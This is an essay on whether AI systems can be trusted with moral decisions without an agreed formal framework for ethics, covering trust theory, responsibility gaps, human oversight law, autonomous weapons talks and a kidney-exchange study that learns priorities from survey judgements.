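# Trusting AI with moral decisions when there is no agreed mathematics of moral reasoning

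## What a formal framework for moral reasoning would be, and why its absence bears on trust

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are involved in a growing number of moral decisions, from matching donated kidneys with patients to advising people in trouble. In *Why should we ever automate moral decision making?* (2023), Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon and Oxford, observed that people happily let AI choose their driving routes, reading and potential dates, but grow uneasy when a decision has a significant moral component. He thinks they have at least one good reason to be uneasy, which is that nobody has a clean, mathematically precise framework for moral reasoning, and he doubts that anyone will find one soon.

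A moral decision here means one that trades off the interests of people or other beings, or may wrong them, so that others can call it right or wrong and not only efficient or inefficient. Sending ten thousand cars an hour past a primary school to save each driver a minute is probably a moral decision, while picking the quickest road home usually isn't. A formal framework is a precise language with rules of inference or calculation that determine what follows from given premises.

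### What logic, probability and game theory supply

Conitzer compares ethics with logic, probability and game theory, each of which helps people decide whether to believe a machine.

The standard tool in logic is the SAT solver, a program that takes a formula over true-or-false variables and searches for values that make the whole formula true. If no such values exist, a modern solver can write out a proof of this, which a separate and much simpler program can check line by line. Conitzer's example is a theorem by Bernardo Subercaseaux and Marijn Heule about filling every cell of an infinite square grid with whole numbers, where two cells with the same number n must be more than n steps apart. They proved that the numbers 1 to 15 are enough to fill the grid and that 1 to 14 are not. The search covers far more cases than a person could read, but anyone who accepts the rules and the small checking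 program doesn't have to trust the solver.

Probability theory fixes how far a belief should move when evidence comes in. The rule is Bayes' theorem:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

where H is the hypothesis and E the evidence. Conitzer mentions the monitoring of the nuclear test ban treaty, where analysts must tell explosions from earthquakes. Take some invented numbers. One tremor in a thousand is an explosion, and a certain signal is fifty times as likely from an explosion as from an earthquake. A tremor with that signal then has about a 5% chance of being an explosion, and an analyst who reports 90% on those figures has made a mistake, however long she has been in the job. People can argue about the one in a thousand. They can't argue about the step from there to 5%.

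Game theory deals with choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Its best-known standard is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone. In rock-paper-scissors each player picks each move at random a third of the time, and then no opponent can beat either of them on average. Poker is vastly bigger, but programs that grew out of the same theory now play it at a superhuman level. (With several players at the table, equilibrium play no longer guarantees against losses. The yardstick that remains is money won, which nobody at a poker table disputes.)

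All of these fields have a precise language, rules that fix what follows, and wide agreement on what counts as success. Ethics can have the language and the rules whenever somebody sits down to write them. Upreti, Ciupa and Belle (2025), in *Towards Developing Ethical Reasoners*, propose a scheme that lists the circumstances a machine may face (c), lists its moral aims (e), gives each aim a weight in each circumstance, and picks the action a with the highest score:

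U(a) = Σᵢ Σⱼ P(cᵢ) · P(eⱼ | cᵢ) · u(a | cᵢ, eⱼ)

This notation is as exact as any in a statistics textbook. But its moral content lies entirely in the weights P(eⱼ | cᵢ) and the values u, which somebody has to supply. In one of their examples, a car's default route leads towards three pedestrians, and the car could turn onto a route with two. They leave open whether it is permitted to turn.

So we lack agreement on what counts as success. Conitzer partly concedes this when he adds that, to the extent moral frameworks exist, they are highly controversial. In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers surveyed 1,785 English-speaking philosophers. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 32% accepted or leaned towards deontology, 31% towards consequentialism (the family of theories that judge acts by their results) and 37% towards virtue ethics. Respondents could back more than one,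 and about a third gave some other answer.

Logic is disputed too, since in the same survey only 54% favoured classical logic and 26% preferred a non-classical one, but the disagreement matters much less there than in ethics. Two logicians who disagree about whether every statement is either true or false can still agree that a given proof obeys the classical rules, and for most practical problems that is enough. Two moral philosophers can agree that an act produces the most welfare and still disagree about whether it is right, which is what they wanted to know.

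### The transplant case and the rival theories

The hope of doing ethics by calculation dates back at least to the seventeenth century, when Gottfried Leibniz imagined a symbolic language in which people in dispute could compute the answer. A century later, Jeremy Bentham proposed to value pleasures and pains by features such as intensity and duration, and to add them up over everyone affected. Programmers have since built moral reasoning models on Bentham's theory. In its simplest form, the method is to add up the welfare each available act would produce and choose the act with the highest total.

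Conitzer's counterexample is familiar in ethics. A patient comes to hospital with a minor illness. Other patients, say five, will die unless they get new organs. If the surgeon kills the first patient and shares out the organs, one person dies and five live, so the simple formula implies that the surgeon should do it. Most people find that conclusion appalling and take it as a reason to reject the formula.

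One defense of adding up welfare is that if hospitals did this, people would be afraid to go to them, and total welfare would fall. That is true of a general practice, but not of a single killing that nobody ever discovers. It also gets the reason wrong, since the objection to killing the patient is surely about the patient, not hospital attendance.

Another repair is to add a penalty for killing, worth k deaths. The surgeon's act now counts as 1 + k deaths against the 5 it prevents, so the formula forbids it if k is above 4. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will hit five people unless someone switches it to a side track, where it will kill one. In the philosophers' survey, 63% of respondents would switch and 13% would not. In the footbridge version, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge onto the track; 22% would push and 56% would not. Both acts cause one death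 and prevent five. The formula therefore permits both if k is below 4 and forbids both if k is above 4, and no value of k gives both majority answers. The formula needs something more, perhaps a distinction between killing a person as a side effect and using the person as a means, but philosophers disagree about that distinction. These answers come from philosophers rather than the public, but philosophers are the people one would expect to know the right formula if there were one.

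The main moral theories locate the surgeon's wrong in different places:

- Utilitarian theories judge acts by the total welfare they produce. Many utilitarians escape the transplant case by applying the test to general rules or policies instead of single acts.
- Deontological theories judge acts by duties, rights and prohibitions, which can forbid the act with the best outcome. The patient has a right not to be killed, and that ends the matter.
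- Virtue ethics starts from character: the right act is the one that a just, honest and compassionate person would do. Nobody like that cuts up a patient who came in with a minor complaint.
- Contractualist theories call an act wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. The patient could very reasonably reject a principle that lets surgeons harvest him.

All four can imply that the surgeon acted wrongly, but for different reasons, and the verdict in the next case depends on those reasons. If one kidney could go either to a young patient who would gain forty years or to an older one who has waited longer, counting life-years may well lead to a different choice than considering what each patient could reasonably object to. An engineer who has to write down an objective must choose one of these approaches or some blend of them, and there is no accepted rule for choosing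 the blend.

### Trust, reliance and warrant

The absence of a formal framework for moral reasoning does not obviously matter for trust. People regularly trust doctors and friends with moral decisions, and they have no such framework either. Machines might be different, and the distinction between trust and reliance helps explain why.

The standard starting point is Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). Baier notes that after someone poisons food on the shelves of the local shop, customers may have no choice but to keep buying there. They can still rely on the new security guards to frighten off poisoners, but they no longer trust the people around them, because they can no longer rely on those people's good will. In Baier's other example, Kant's neighbours used his regular walks as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them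 down, let alone betrayed them.

Good will turned out to be a shaky criterion for trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* reports the objections that people trust strangers without presuming any good will, and that a confidence trickster relies on his victim's good will without trusting her. Some later writers instead distinguish trust from reliance by the kind of expectation involved. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) attributes to Nickel and Vaesen the view that I rely on you when I predict what you will do, and trust you when I judge that you ought to do it. To cover both camps, reliance can be defined as acting on the expectation that a person or system will perform as needed. Trust is then reliance with the added expectation that the other party will answer to one's interests or to moral reasons, so that failure can count as betrayal.

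Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, argues that nobody can trust an AI system in that fuller sense. People can have confidence in a system, think it competent and be vulnerable to what it does. But it has no feelings that could amount to good will, and nobody can hold it responsible, so it cannot betray anyone. Ryan borrows an example from Herman Tavani, who imagines ordering the humanlike robot driver of a self-driving car to run a red light because his wife needs to get to hospital. The robot refuses, because its job is to protect the passengers. Tavani feels let down but admits that it would be unfair to call this betrayal, since the robot's programming left it no other option. Ryan thinks people can instead trust the organisation behind the machine. For example, eBay's users rely on its algorithms and trust the company. Ryan wrote about narrow systems, before the present generation of chatbots,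 but the argument depends on feeling and responsibility, so greater skill alone wouldn't overcome it. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026), which draws on African philosophical traditions, also ties genuine trust to responsibilities on both sides, and holds that the usual criteria for trustworthy AI are not enough for it.

Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, disagree. A heart's function is to pump blood, so there are facts about how it should beat. They argue that AI systems also have functions, so there are facts about how they should work, and that being trustworthy means being disposed to work that way. They don't think it absurd to say that a machine can betray someone, since norms apply to machines and people can hold machines to those norms. They also point out that people speak of trusting their cars, and that patients who distrust a good cancer-detecting system may refuse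 to rely on it.

J. Adam Carter, a critic of Kelp and Simion's account, raises the example of YouTube's recommender system, which could fulfil its function of keeping people watching by feeding them conspiracy theories. Kelp and Simion reply that such a system is trustworthy when it comes to keeping people watching. Their reply is consistent, but it shows how little the account helps with moral decisions. On this account, a machine is trustworthy relative to its function, and if its function is to decide rightly, somebody still has to say what deciding rightly means.

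Ferrario (2026), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, sees no end to this dispute and proposes starting from reliance. On this account, trust is a measure of how efficiently a person relies on an AI, for instance with how little monitoring. This approach seems sensible for a practical decision about a machine, and it makes the evidence for relying on the machine even more important.

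How much people trust an AI system can be completely unrelated to how much trust the evidence supports. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) proposes testing this by measuring users' trust in a system, secretly making the system worse or better, and measuring their trust again. If it doesn't change, the system's actual quality was not causing it, and the trust is unwarranted. An attractive interface can produce such trust. The paper also holds that all trust in AI is trust that the system will keep to some contract, and that the contract must be explicit.

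The contract for a SAT solver is easy to write: every proof it prints will pass the checker. The obvious contract for moral decisions is that the machine will decide rightly, but that is hard to make precise without a formal framework. Jacovi and colleagues describe this problem for fairness. One formal measure requires a lender to approve the same share of applicants from each group, while another requires its error rates to be the same for each group. Each captures part of what people mean by fairness, but no solution satisfies all such measures at once. The usual ways of earning warranted trust have a similar problem. A user can inspect the system's reasoning, but needs a prior idea of what good reasoning looks like. Testers can build up a track record, but then the user is trusting the test, which needs an answer key. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that personal and moral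 advice may have no single objectively correct answer. A high score on a moral test may then show only that the machine agrees with whoever wrote the key.

Narrower contracts are still possible. Testers can check that a system never recommends killing patients for their organs, or that it ignores an applicant's race. Conitzer expects frameworks for a single ethical issue to fare better than a general one, though they will have limited use. The doctor's patients have more to go on than her record, because she can care about them and answer for what she does. But if Ryan is right, people can only rely on a machine, and that reliance has to rest on its performance against some standard. Contested moral decisions have no agreed standard.

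People disagree about what follows from this. Some hold that moral decisions should stay with human beings, who can grasp moral reasons and take the blame. Others expect machines to make some of these decisions anyway, for reasons such as speed and scale, and want them to learn how from human judgements. Conitzer leans towards this view. A third group wants programmers to write a machine's principles in a formal language and prove that the machine follows them. And some philosophers would treat the choice of moral theory as one more uncertainty, give each theory a probability, and weight its verdicts accordingly. These groups disagree about whether moral judgement can be expressed in formal terms, whether a formal rule can settle a moral disagreement or merely restates it, how well today's models judge, and what makes people accept or resist a machine's decision. On the last question, experimenters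 have found an aversion to algorithms even where the machine does as well as a person.

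## The view that moral decisions should stay with people

Damon Horowitz, a philosopher at Columbia University and formerly Google's in-house philosopher, told a conference at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that businesses should not hand their ethical decisions to AI. According to Ethical Systems' *The Case Against A.I. Controlling Our Moral Compass*, he argued that algorithms work with incomplete information, that nobody can see how they reach their decisions, and that it would be undignified for people to use machines as ethical proxies out of convenience. The first two objections also apply to many managers, and better data and explanations might address them, but the indignity would remain however well the machine performed.

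Philosophers who want to keep moral decisions with people have mostly looked for objections that would hold even if the machine made fewer mistakes than a person. This gives them an advantage, since nobody agrees on how to count the mistakes.

### Acting for the right reasons

An autonomous weapon picks its own targets and attacks them. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) try to support the widespread moral aversion to such weapons, because they thought the existing philosophical arguments often lacked substance. They first object that no list of rules can capture moral judgement, so programmers can't give it to a machine. Their second objection is that even if a machine made the same choices as a good soldier, or better ones, something would still be wrong.

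Purves and colleagues ask the reader to imagine a man who hates an ethnic group and longs to kill its members. When a neighbouring state, where most people belong to that group, invades his country, he enlists, kills only enemy soldiers and breaks no law of war. He acts as a good soldier would, but for a terrible reason, and most people think this counts against sending him to fight. In a second example the soldier is a sociopath, who hates nobody but isn't moved by moral considerations. A few such people slip into every army, but a state that recruited them in large numbers, as a policy, would be doing something worse. Purves and colleagues think deploying autonomous weapons is like adopting that policy.

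This comparison depends on a claim about what it takes to act for a reason. On one common account, the agent needs a suitable belief and desire. On another, it must regard some fact as counting in favour of the act. Those who make the comparison hold that a machine does neither. It can detect a white flag and hold fire, but it doesn't see the flag as a reason to spare anyone. Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, likewise call it plausible that robots will lack many of the capacities people need for moral decisions, such as empathy.

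The 2015 article was about narrow systems that couldn't hold a conversation. Today's language models can explain why nobody should shoot at a white flag, so the claim now depends on whether a system that produces the right reason also acts on it. Philosophers disagree about that, and better behaviour alone wouldn't settle the question.

Purves and colleagues offer the objection as one strong reason against autonomous weapons, but they think other reasons can outweigh it, for instance if the weapons made far fewer mistakes than soldiers do. They also accept the odd consequence that the objection applies to a landmine that could tell soldiers from children, but not to an ordinary mine, because an ordinary mine doesn't choose its victims. They still think the selective mine would be an improvement.

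John Stuart Mill gave the classic reason to doubt that motives matter this much. He wrote that someone who saves a drowning person does the right thing, whether out of duty or in the hope of a reward, and that the motive only affects what we should think of the rescuer. A patient who loses out on a kidney may be told that it went to someone else because that person had almost no chance of another match. Whether this justifies the choice doesn't depend on what went on inside the matching program. The people who wrote the program's rule may also have had excellent reasons for it.

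Part of the unease about the two soldiers is about what they would do next. The racist may not stop at enemy soldiers, and nothing will restrain the sociopath when he has no orders to follow. Tests can at least address that worry about reliability. The rest of the objection seems less important than a difference in lives lost. If soldiers would kill ten civilians in an operation and a machine would kill eight, an army that sent the soldiers would have to tell two families that the soldiers' reasons mattered more than their relatives' lives. The objection is stronger when the motive is part of what someone is owed, as with an apology or a judge's mercy.

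### Who is to blame

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias gave the name "responsibility gap" to a harm caused by a machine for which no person seems fairly to blame. Robert Sparrow made the idea famous in 2007 by applying it to weapons. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. It is fair to blame people for a harm only if they could have foreseen it and had some control over it.
2. A learning machine's behaviour depends on its data and on what happens to it in use, so its makers can't predict everything it will do.
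3. The person who switches it on usually knows even less about how it works, and doesn't choose the particular act.
4. Blaming the machine is pointless, because it can't suffer a punishment.
5. So when the machine does wrong, there may be nobody whom it is fair to blame.

Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have clearly surrendered. If a pilot did this, a court could try the pilot for a war crime. But the aircraft's programmers never told it to bomb the soldiers, and perhaps warned the buyer that it might choose badly. The commander didn't pick the target. Sparrow thinks that fighting a war justly requires someone who can be held responsible for each death, and concludes that it is wrong to use such weapons at all. Campaigners still make a version of this argument. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons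 Threat* (2026) lists the erosion of accountability among the risks.

The argument is weakest between steps 3 and 5. A person who can't foresee a particular act may still foresee that something like it will happen. Someone who keeps a tiger in the suburbs can't predict which neighbour it will bite, but is to blame for keeping it there if it gets out. Similarly, a commander who deploys a weapon he knows is unpredictable risks other people's lives, and it seems fair to blame him for taking that risk.

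Legislators can also decide in advance who will pay. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 makes manufacturers liable for defective software, including AI, without proof that they were at fault. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after it is sold, the feature that worried Matthias. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injury and property damage, so it wouldn't help someone whose loan application was unfairly rejected by a bank's software.

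Defenders of the gap can answer that paying is different from being guilty. If the makers tested the machine properly and the users followed the instructions, the victim's family may receive compensation and still have nobody to blame. The same is true when a careful surgeon's patient dies. Purves and colleagues note that when a robot performs admirably there is nobody to praise, yet this "merit gap" seems much less serious. They wonder whether people are inconsistent about how much agency they credit to machines.

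The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* proposes a different solution. Military robots will sometimes fail to tell combatants from civilians, so engineers have a reason to build them to interpret human blame and respond to it. This might well produce better robots, but I doubt many bereaved families would see blaming such a robot as any different from reporting a software fault.

The argument supports only a requirement that someone accept responsibility before the machine is switched on. This is much weaker than a ban, and it helps only if institutions name the responsible person or firm.

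### Taking a machine's word for it

Moral deference means adopting a moral view because someone else holds it, without seeing the reasons for oneself. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) introduces the debate about it with two examples. Most people believe that matter has more than four phases because physicists told them so, and nobody thinks less of them for it. But it seems odd to believe that eating meat is wrong only because a friend, a priest or an ethics professor said so.

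Alison Hills has given the best-known explanation of the oddness. She thinks morality calls for understanding as well as true belief. A person who understands why something is wrong can explain it in her own words and work out the answer in a similar case. Someone who has merely heard that eating beef is wrong can't work out from that whether eating oysters is wrong too, and she can justify herself to others only by citing her adviser. This would be true even if the adviser were never mistaken. Landes and colleagues list further complaints from the literature, including that deference stunts moral growth and that people who defer contribute less to their moral community.

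Sarah McGrath points out that it is hard to choose a moral adviser. Anyone can check a weather forecaster against the weather, but there is no similar check on a moral expert. People have to judge the expert by their own moral opinions, which are least reliable on the questions where they most need help. This seems to me the most damaging point against machines, because their users can't rely on having known them for years.

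Still, people do defer to wise friends, and often they should. Karen Jones describes a man, Peter, who is bad at noticing sexism and knows it. When the women he lives with tell him that someone is sexist, he is right to believe them, even if he can't see it himself. If he insisted on working it out alone, his mistakes would harm other people. Likewise, when a doctor wrongs a patient, it doesn't help the patient that the doctor reasoned independently.

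An adviser can also give reasons for its verdict. Landes and colleagues argue that if users weigh those reasons for themselves, it doesn't matter that a language model produced them without any concern for truth, since even a liar can make a good point. They add that people often change their minds partly because of the argument and partly because of who made it. Their own experiments suggest that many users defer to the adviser instead of weighing its reasons.

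Hills's argument is also about the person who holds the moral belief, so it applies well to a chatbot user who wants to know how to treat her mother. It applies less well to a program that ranks ten thousand patients, where nobody forms a moral belief about each one. In that case, it supports a duty on the hospital to have someone who can explain the ranking.

### Losing the skill

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology, argued in 2015 that machines could cause moral deskilling. She starts from Aristotle's view that people acquire practical wisdom the way they acquire a craft, by doing it repeatedly and learning from the results. If machines take over the hard cases, people get less practice, and the next generation may never develop the skill. People could easily miss the loss, because the decisions might look fine as long as the machines kept working.

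Some of the clearest evidence of deskilling comes from medicine. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot precancerous growths. Doctors found growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of those they did without it afterwards. The study didn't assign the AI at random, so something else may explain part of the drop. Spotting growths is also very different from deciding what is fair, so the finding may not apply to moral decisions.

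Moral practice is also much harder to avoid than practice at colonoscopy, because people who never decide who gets a kidney transplant still make moral decisions about their children and colleagues. Vallor herself accepts that technology could build moral skill as well as erode it, and some ethicists have proposed artificial moral advisers that ask the user Socratic questions instead of giving verdicts. Specialised skills, such as those of a triage nurse or a targeting officer, are at greater risk, and the people who have them would also have to catch the machine's errors.

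### What the law requires

Supporters of this view usually want a person to be able to step in when a machine makes a moral decision, and few want to keep machines out of such decisions entirely. In *Contesting Artificial Moral Agents*, Aijaz (2026) argues that the most important test of any machine that makes moral decisions is whether people can give it feedback, intervene and override it, with the human decision taking precedence. Aijaz concedes that in healthcare and war it isn't always possible to contest a decision immediately.

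EU law already contains a version of this demand. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented, but that person can still demand human intervention and contest the result. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score from the German agency SCHUFA was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it, even though the lender made the final decision.

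The EU's AI Act goes further for the systems it classes as high-risk, which include many used in hiring, credit and public benefits. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine suggests. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. But the EU has postponed the high-risk duties, which did not yet apply in late 2026.

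The AI Act doesn't cover military systems. States discuss those in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where progress has been slow. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the convention's Group of Governmental Experts, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention, but even that wording was provisional. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* records that one delegation wanted to prohibit any system that doesn't allow meaningful human control. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript.

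The convention's review conference then had to decide what to do with the report. Two days in, the International Committee of the Red Cross warned in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) that states had to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026). The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a deal, as CNA notes in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

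On 21 November 2026, nations agreed to continue U.N. talks on autonomous weapons for two more years. They agreed to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The experts can recommend whether the result should be a binding protocol, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). At the end of 2026, there was still no treaty dedicated to autonomous weapons.

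The Red Cross wants to ban two kinds of autonomous weapon, those that are unpredictable and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. The ban on unpredictable weapons fits the worry about responsibility. The ban on targeting people is closer to Purves and colleagues' objection, since it would apply even to a weapon that hit exactly what its makers intended.

### Whether reviewers correct the machine

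All these rules depend on people using their power to overrule a machine when it is wrong. In 2014 Polish job centres began using a computer to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. The low rate suggests that clerks approved results without checking them, but they would also have made few changes if the results were usually right.

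To tell the difference, researchers need cases where they know the machine is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists mammograms to classify, along with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the figures were 82% and 46%. Experience helped a lot, which gives some support to Vallor's worry, but even the most experienced radiologists made many more errors when the suggestion was wrong.

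Reviewers did better in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff on a child-welfare hotline use a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault made the system show some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, though they didn't know about the fault. They also had other information about the family, which probably explains much of the difference.

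Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, people working with an AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. When the people alone were better than the AI, the combination tended to beat both. Human review therefore seems most useful where people are better judges than the AI, but whether they are is disputed for contested moral decisions.

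Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. He thinks requiring oversight can make matters worse because it makes bad systems look respectable, and he wants agencies to show that oversight works before they rely on it.

The reviewer may also be blamed for a system she had little real control over. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver was looking at her phone. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment.

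## The view that some moral decisions should be automated, with machines learning from people

Uber put a safety driver in its test car so that a person could take over in an emergency. Conitzer doubts that a last-second handover does much good. In his example, an accident happens right in front of a self-driving car. The car can brake hard, which puts the people inside at some risk, or swerve and perhaps hit the car in the next lane. A passenger who suddenly gets the wheel back has little idea what is happening around the car, so the car has to make this moral decision itself.

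He gives seven reasons for expecting AI systems to make moral decisions even though nobody has a formal framework for such decisions: speed, scale, complex optimisation, better models of the world, transparency of process, people's poor judgement in some conditions, and cost. He doesn't claim that the benefits outweigh the downsides in any of his examples. He wants the list to be useful even to someone who opposes all of these uses, if only to understand why others go ahead with them.

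### Seven reasons and their risks

Conitzer judges the danger of each kind of automation mostly by whether people can check the machine's decisions. When a machine acts because people are too slow, nobody can check in time, and he sees no inherent limit on how bad the consequences could be. He mentions cyberwarfare as another example of this kind.

Scale is a less worrying reason to automate moral decisions. A company may have to decide, for each of millions of users, whether to show a potentially sensitive advert, and the right answer can depend on details about the user. These decisions matter a lot in total, even though each one matters little, and no company could have a person make them all. Staff can still review a sample, and do so more often when the decisions are more important.

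Conitzer recommends the same safeguard when AI is used to cut costs. He imagines a government health hotline that uses AI to save money, although callers would be better off talking to a trained person straight away. The AI has to decide which callers get through to the few people on duty. The hotline could still be worthwhile if, for example, the government spent the savings on preventive health education.

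In kidney exchanges, the reason to automate is that the optimisation is complex. A program searches a vast number of possible matchings between donors and patients. A committee could choose from a shortlist, but the program has to draw it up, and without a moral criterion it may leave out the best option. Listing every reasonable option would defeat the purpose of using a program. People can at least compare the program's answer with one of their own, which limits the risk.

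The risk is much higher when the machine can predict the consequences of a decision better than people can. An AI system that designs drugs may predict their effects better than any chemist. To propose a drug, it has to weigh the expected benefits against the side effects, and it may not be able to explain its choice in words. Without that explanation, people can't review the decision effectively.

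A transparent process is an advantage because an official who matches patients with donors may be biased or take a bribe. Nobody can bribe a program, and auditors can test it on as many invented cases as they like. Much of this advantage disappears if officials can overrule the program whenever they want, but if they promise never to overrule it, they can't correct its mistakes. As a possible compromise, Conitzer suggests letting a supermajority of human judges overrule it.

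His remaining reason is that people judge badly when they are drunk, tired, ill or personally involved. He imagines software that holds back unwise emails after a late night of drinking. One such email warns a friend to ditch the man she was just talking to. The sender may regret it in the morning, but may also be right about the man. Another person could quickly check the email before the software blocks it, though in other cases there would be no time.

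Most of these reasons explain why somebody will want to automate a decision but don't show that they should. The cost argument even includes the premise that the machine does the job worse. An obvious reply to the speed argument is that engineers can choose the car's rule months in advance, so people still make the moral decision. But this works only for situations the engineers foresee. In other situations, the car needs a way to extend the judgments people would make about familiar cases to new ones, which its designers hope it can learn.

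### How a kidney exchange can learn from a survey

In principle, an AI system could learn ethics from scratch by interacting with other agents in a rich enough simulated world. Conitzer doubts that any existing training environment is rich enough, or that anyone would know how to use one that was. He thinks having machines learn from people is more promising, and he helped build the best-known example of this approach.

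Some patients who need a kidney have a friend or relative who is willing to give one but isn't a medical match. In a kidney exchange, two such pairs can swap donors, or more pairs can form a longer cycle. Surgeons operate on everyone in a cycle at the same time, so that no donor can back out after their own patient has received a kidney. The usual aim is to arrange as many transplants as possible.

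Maximising the number of transplants in a kidney exchange often leaves ties. Suppose one pair has a patient with blood type A and a donor with type B, and two other pairs each have a patient with type B and a donor with type A. The first pair can swap with either of the others, but not both, so one patient with type B goes without a kidney. Either swap gives two transplants, and which type B patient gets the kidney depends on technical details of the program. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, asked whether people's moral judgements could break such ties instead.

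They first asked 100 online workers to name four patient attributes that a kidney policy morally ought to take into account and four that it ought not to. Workers listed age 80 times as something to count and 10 times as something to ignore, although the researchers had mentioned it as an example, which probably raised its score. Health-related behaviour, such as diet and drug use, had 53 votes for and 5 against, and general health had 44 and 9. Having dependents was far behind with 18 and 5, so the researchers kept only the top three.

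Next they gave each attribute two possible values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before the diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. This gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 profiles and 28 possible pairs. They showed all 28 pairs to each of 289 new participants and asked which patient in each pair should get the one available kidney. The participants took about seven minutes on average, or roughly 15 seconds per decision.

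The researchers then fitted a weight to each profile with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of ranking players from the results of their matches:

P(i over j) = w_i / (w_i + w_j)

Here w_i is the weight of profile i, and P(i over j) is the probability that a randomly chosen participant picks i over j. If one profile has weight 1 and another has weight 0.25, the model predicts that people will choose the first 1 / 1.25 = 80% of the time. Only the ratio matters, so weights of 4 and 1 would give the same prediction. The fitting program looks for the weights that best match all the choices together. These are the results, with the top profile set to 1:

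| Age | Drinks before diagnosis | Other illness | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | one a month | none | 1.000 |
| 30 | one a month | skin cancer in remission | 0.236 |
| 30 | five a day | none | 0.103 |
| 70 | one a month | none | 0.070 |
| 30 | five a day | skin cancer in remission | 0.036 |
| 70 | one a month | skin cancer in remission | 0.024 |
| 70 | five a day | none | 0.011 |
| 70 | five a day | skin cancer in remission | 0.003 |

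In the last step, the program finds the largest possible number of transplants. Then, from the matchings that achieve that number, it picks the one whose patients have the highest total weight. Freedman and colleagues insisted that the program never give up a transplant to help a preferred patient, because they had never asked anyone to compare, say, two young patients with three old ones.

They tested the method by running 20 simulations of five years of daily matching. The ordinary program and the new one both matched about 62% of patients. The ordinary program matched patients of all profiles at about the same rate, while the new one matched patients with the top profile nearly twice as often as those with the bottom one. Most of the difference was among pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB.

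A weight of 0.236 for the second patient profile means that about four people in five chose the first profile over it. It doesn't mean that they thought saving the second patient was about a quarter as important. If everyone very slightly preferred saving a 30-year-old to saving a 31-year-old, the model would give the younger patient a far higher weight, even though nobody thought the difference was important. Freedman and colleagues noticed this and repeated the simulation with weights that kept the order but were almost equal, from 1 down to 0.993. The results hardly changed, so what mattered for breaking ties was the ranking. A program that had to choose between saving one patient and saving two would need numbers that a survey like this doesn't provide.

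Freedman and colleagues didn't recommend using their weights in a real exchange. They wanted patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff to take part first, with expert advice on matters such as the outlook for a patient whose cancer is in remission.

### People who change their answers or won't choose

The method assumes that each person has a stable moral preference for the survey to measure. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this by asking people to choose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks, with six of the comparisons shown repeatedly. In their larger study, 52 people answered enough questions to be included. When one patient was clearly the better choice, they gave the same answer about 99% of the time. In controversial cases they departed from their usual answer about 12% to 14% of the time,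 and only 5 of the 52 were consistent throughout.

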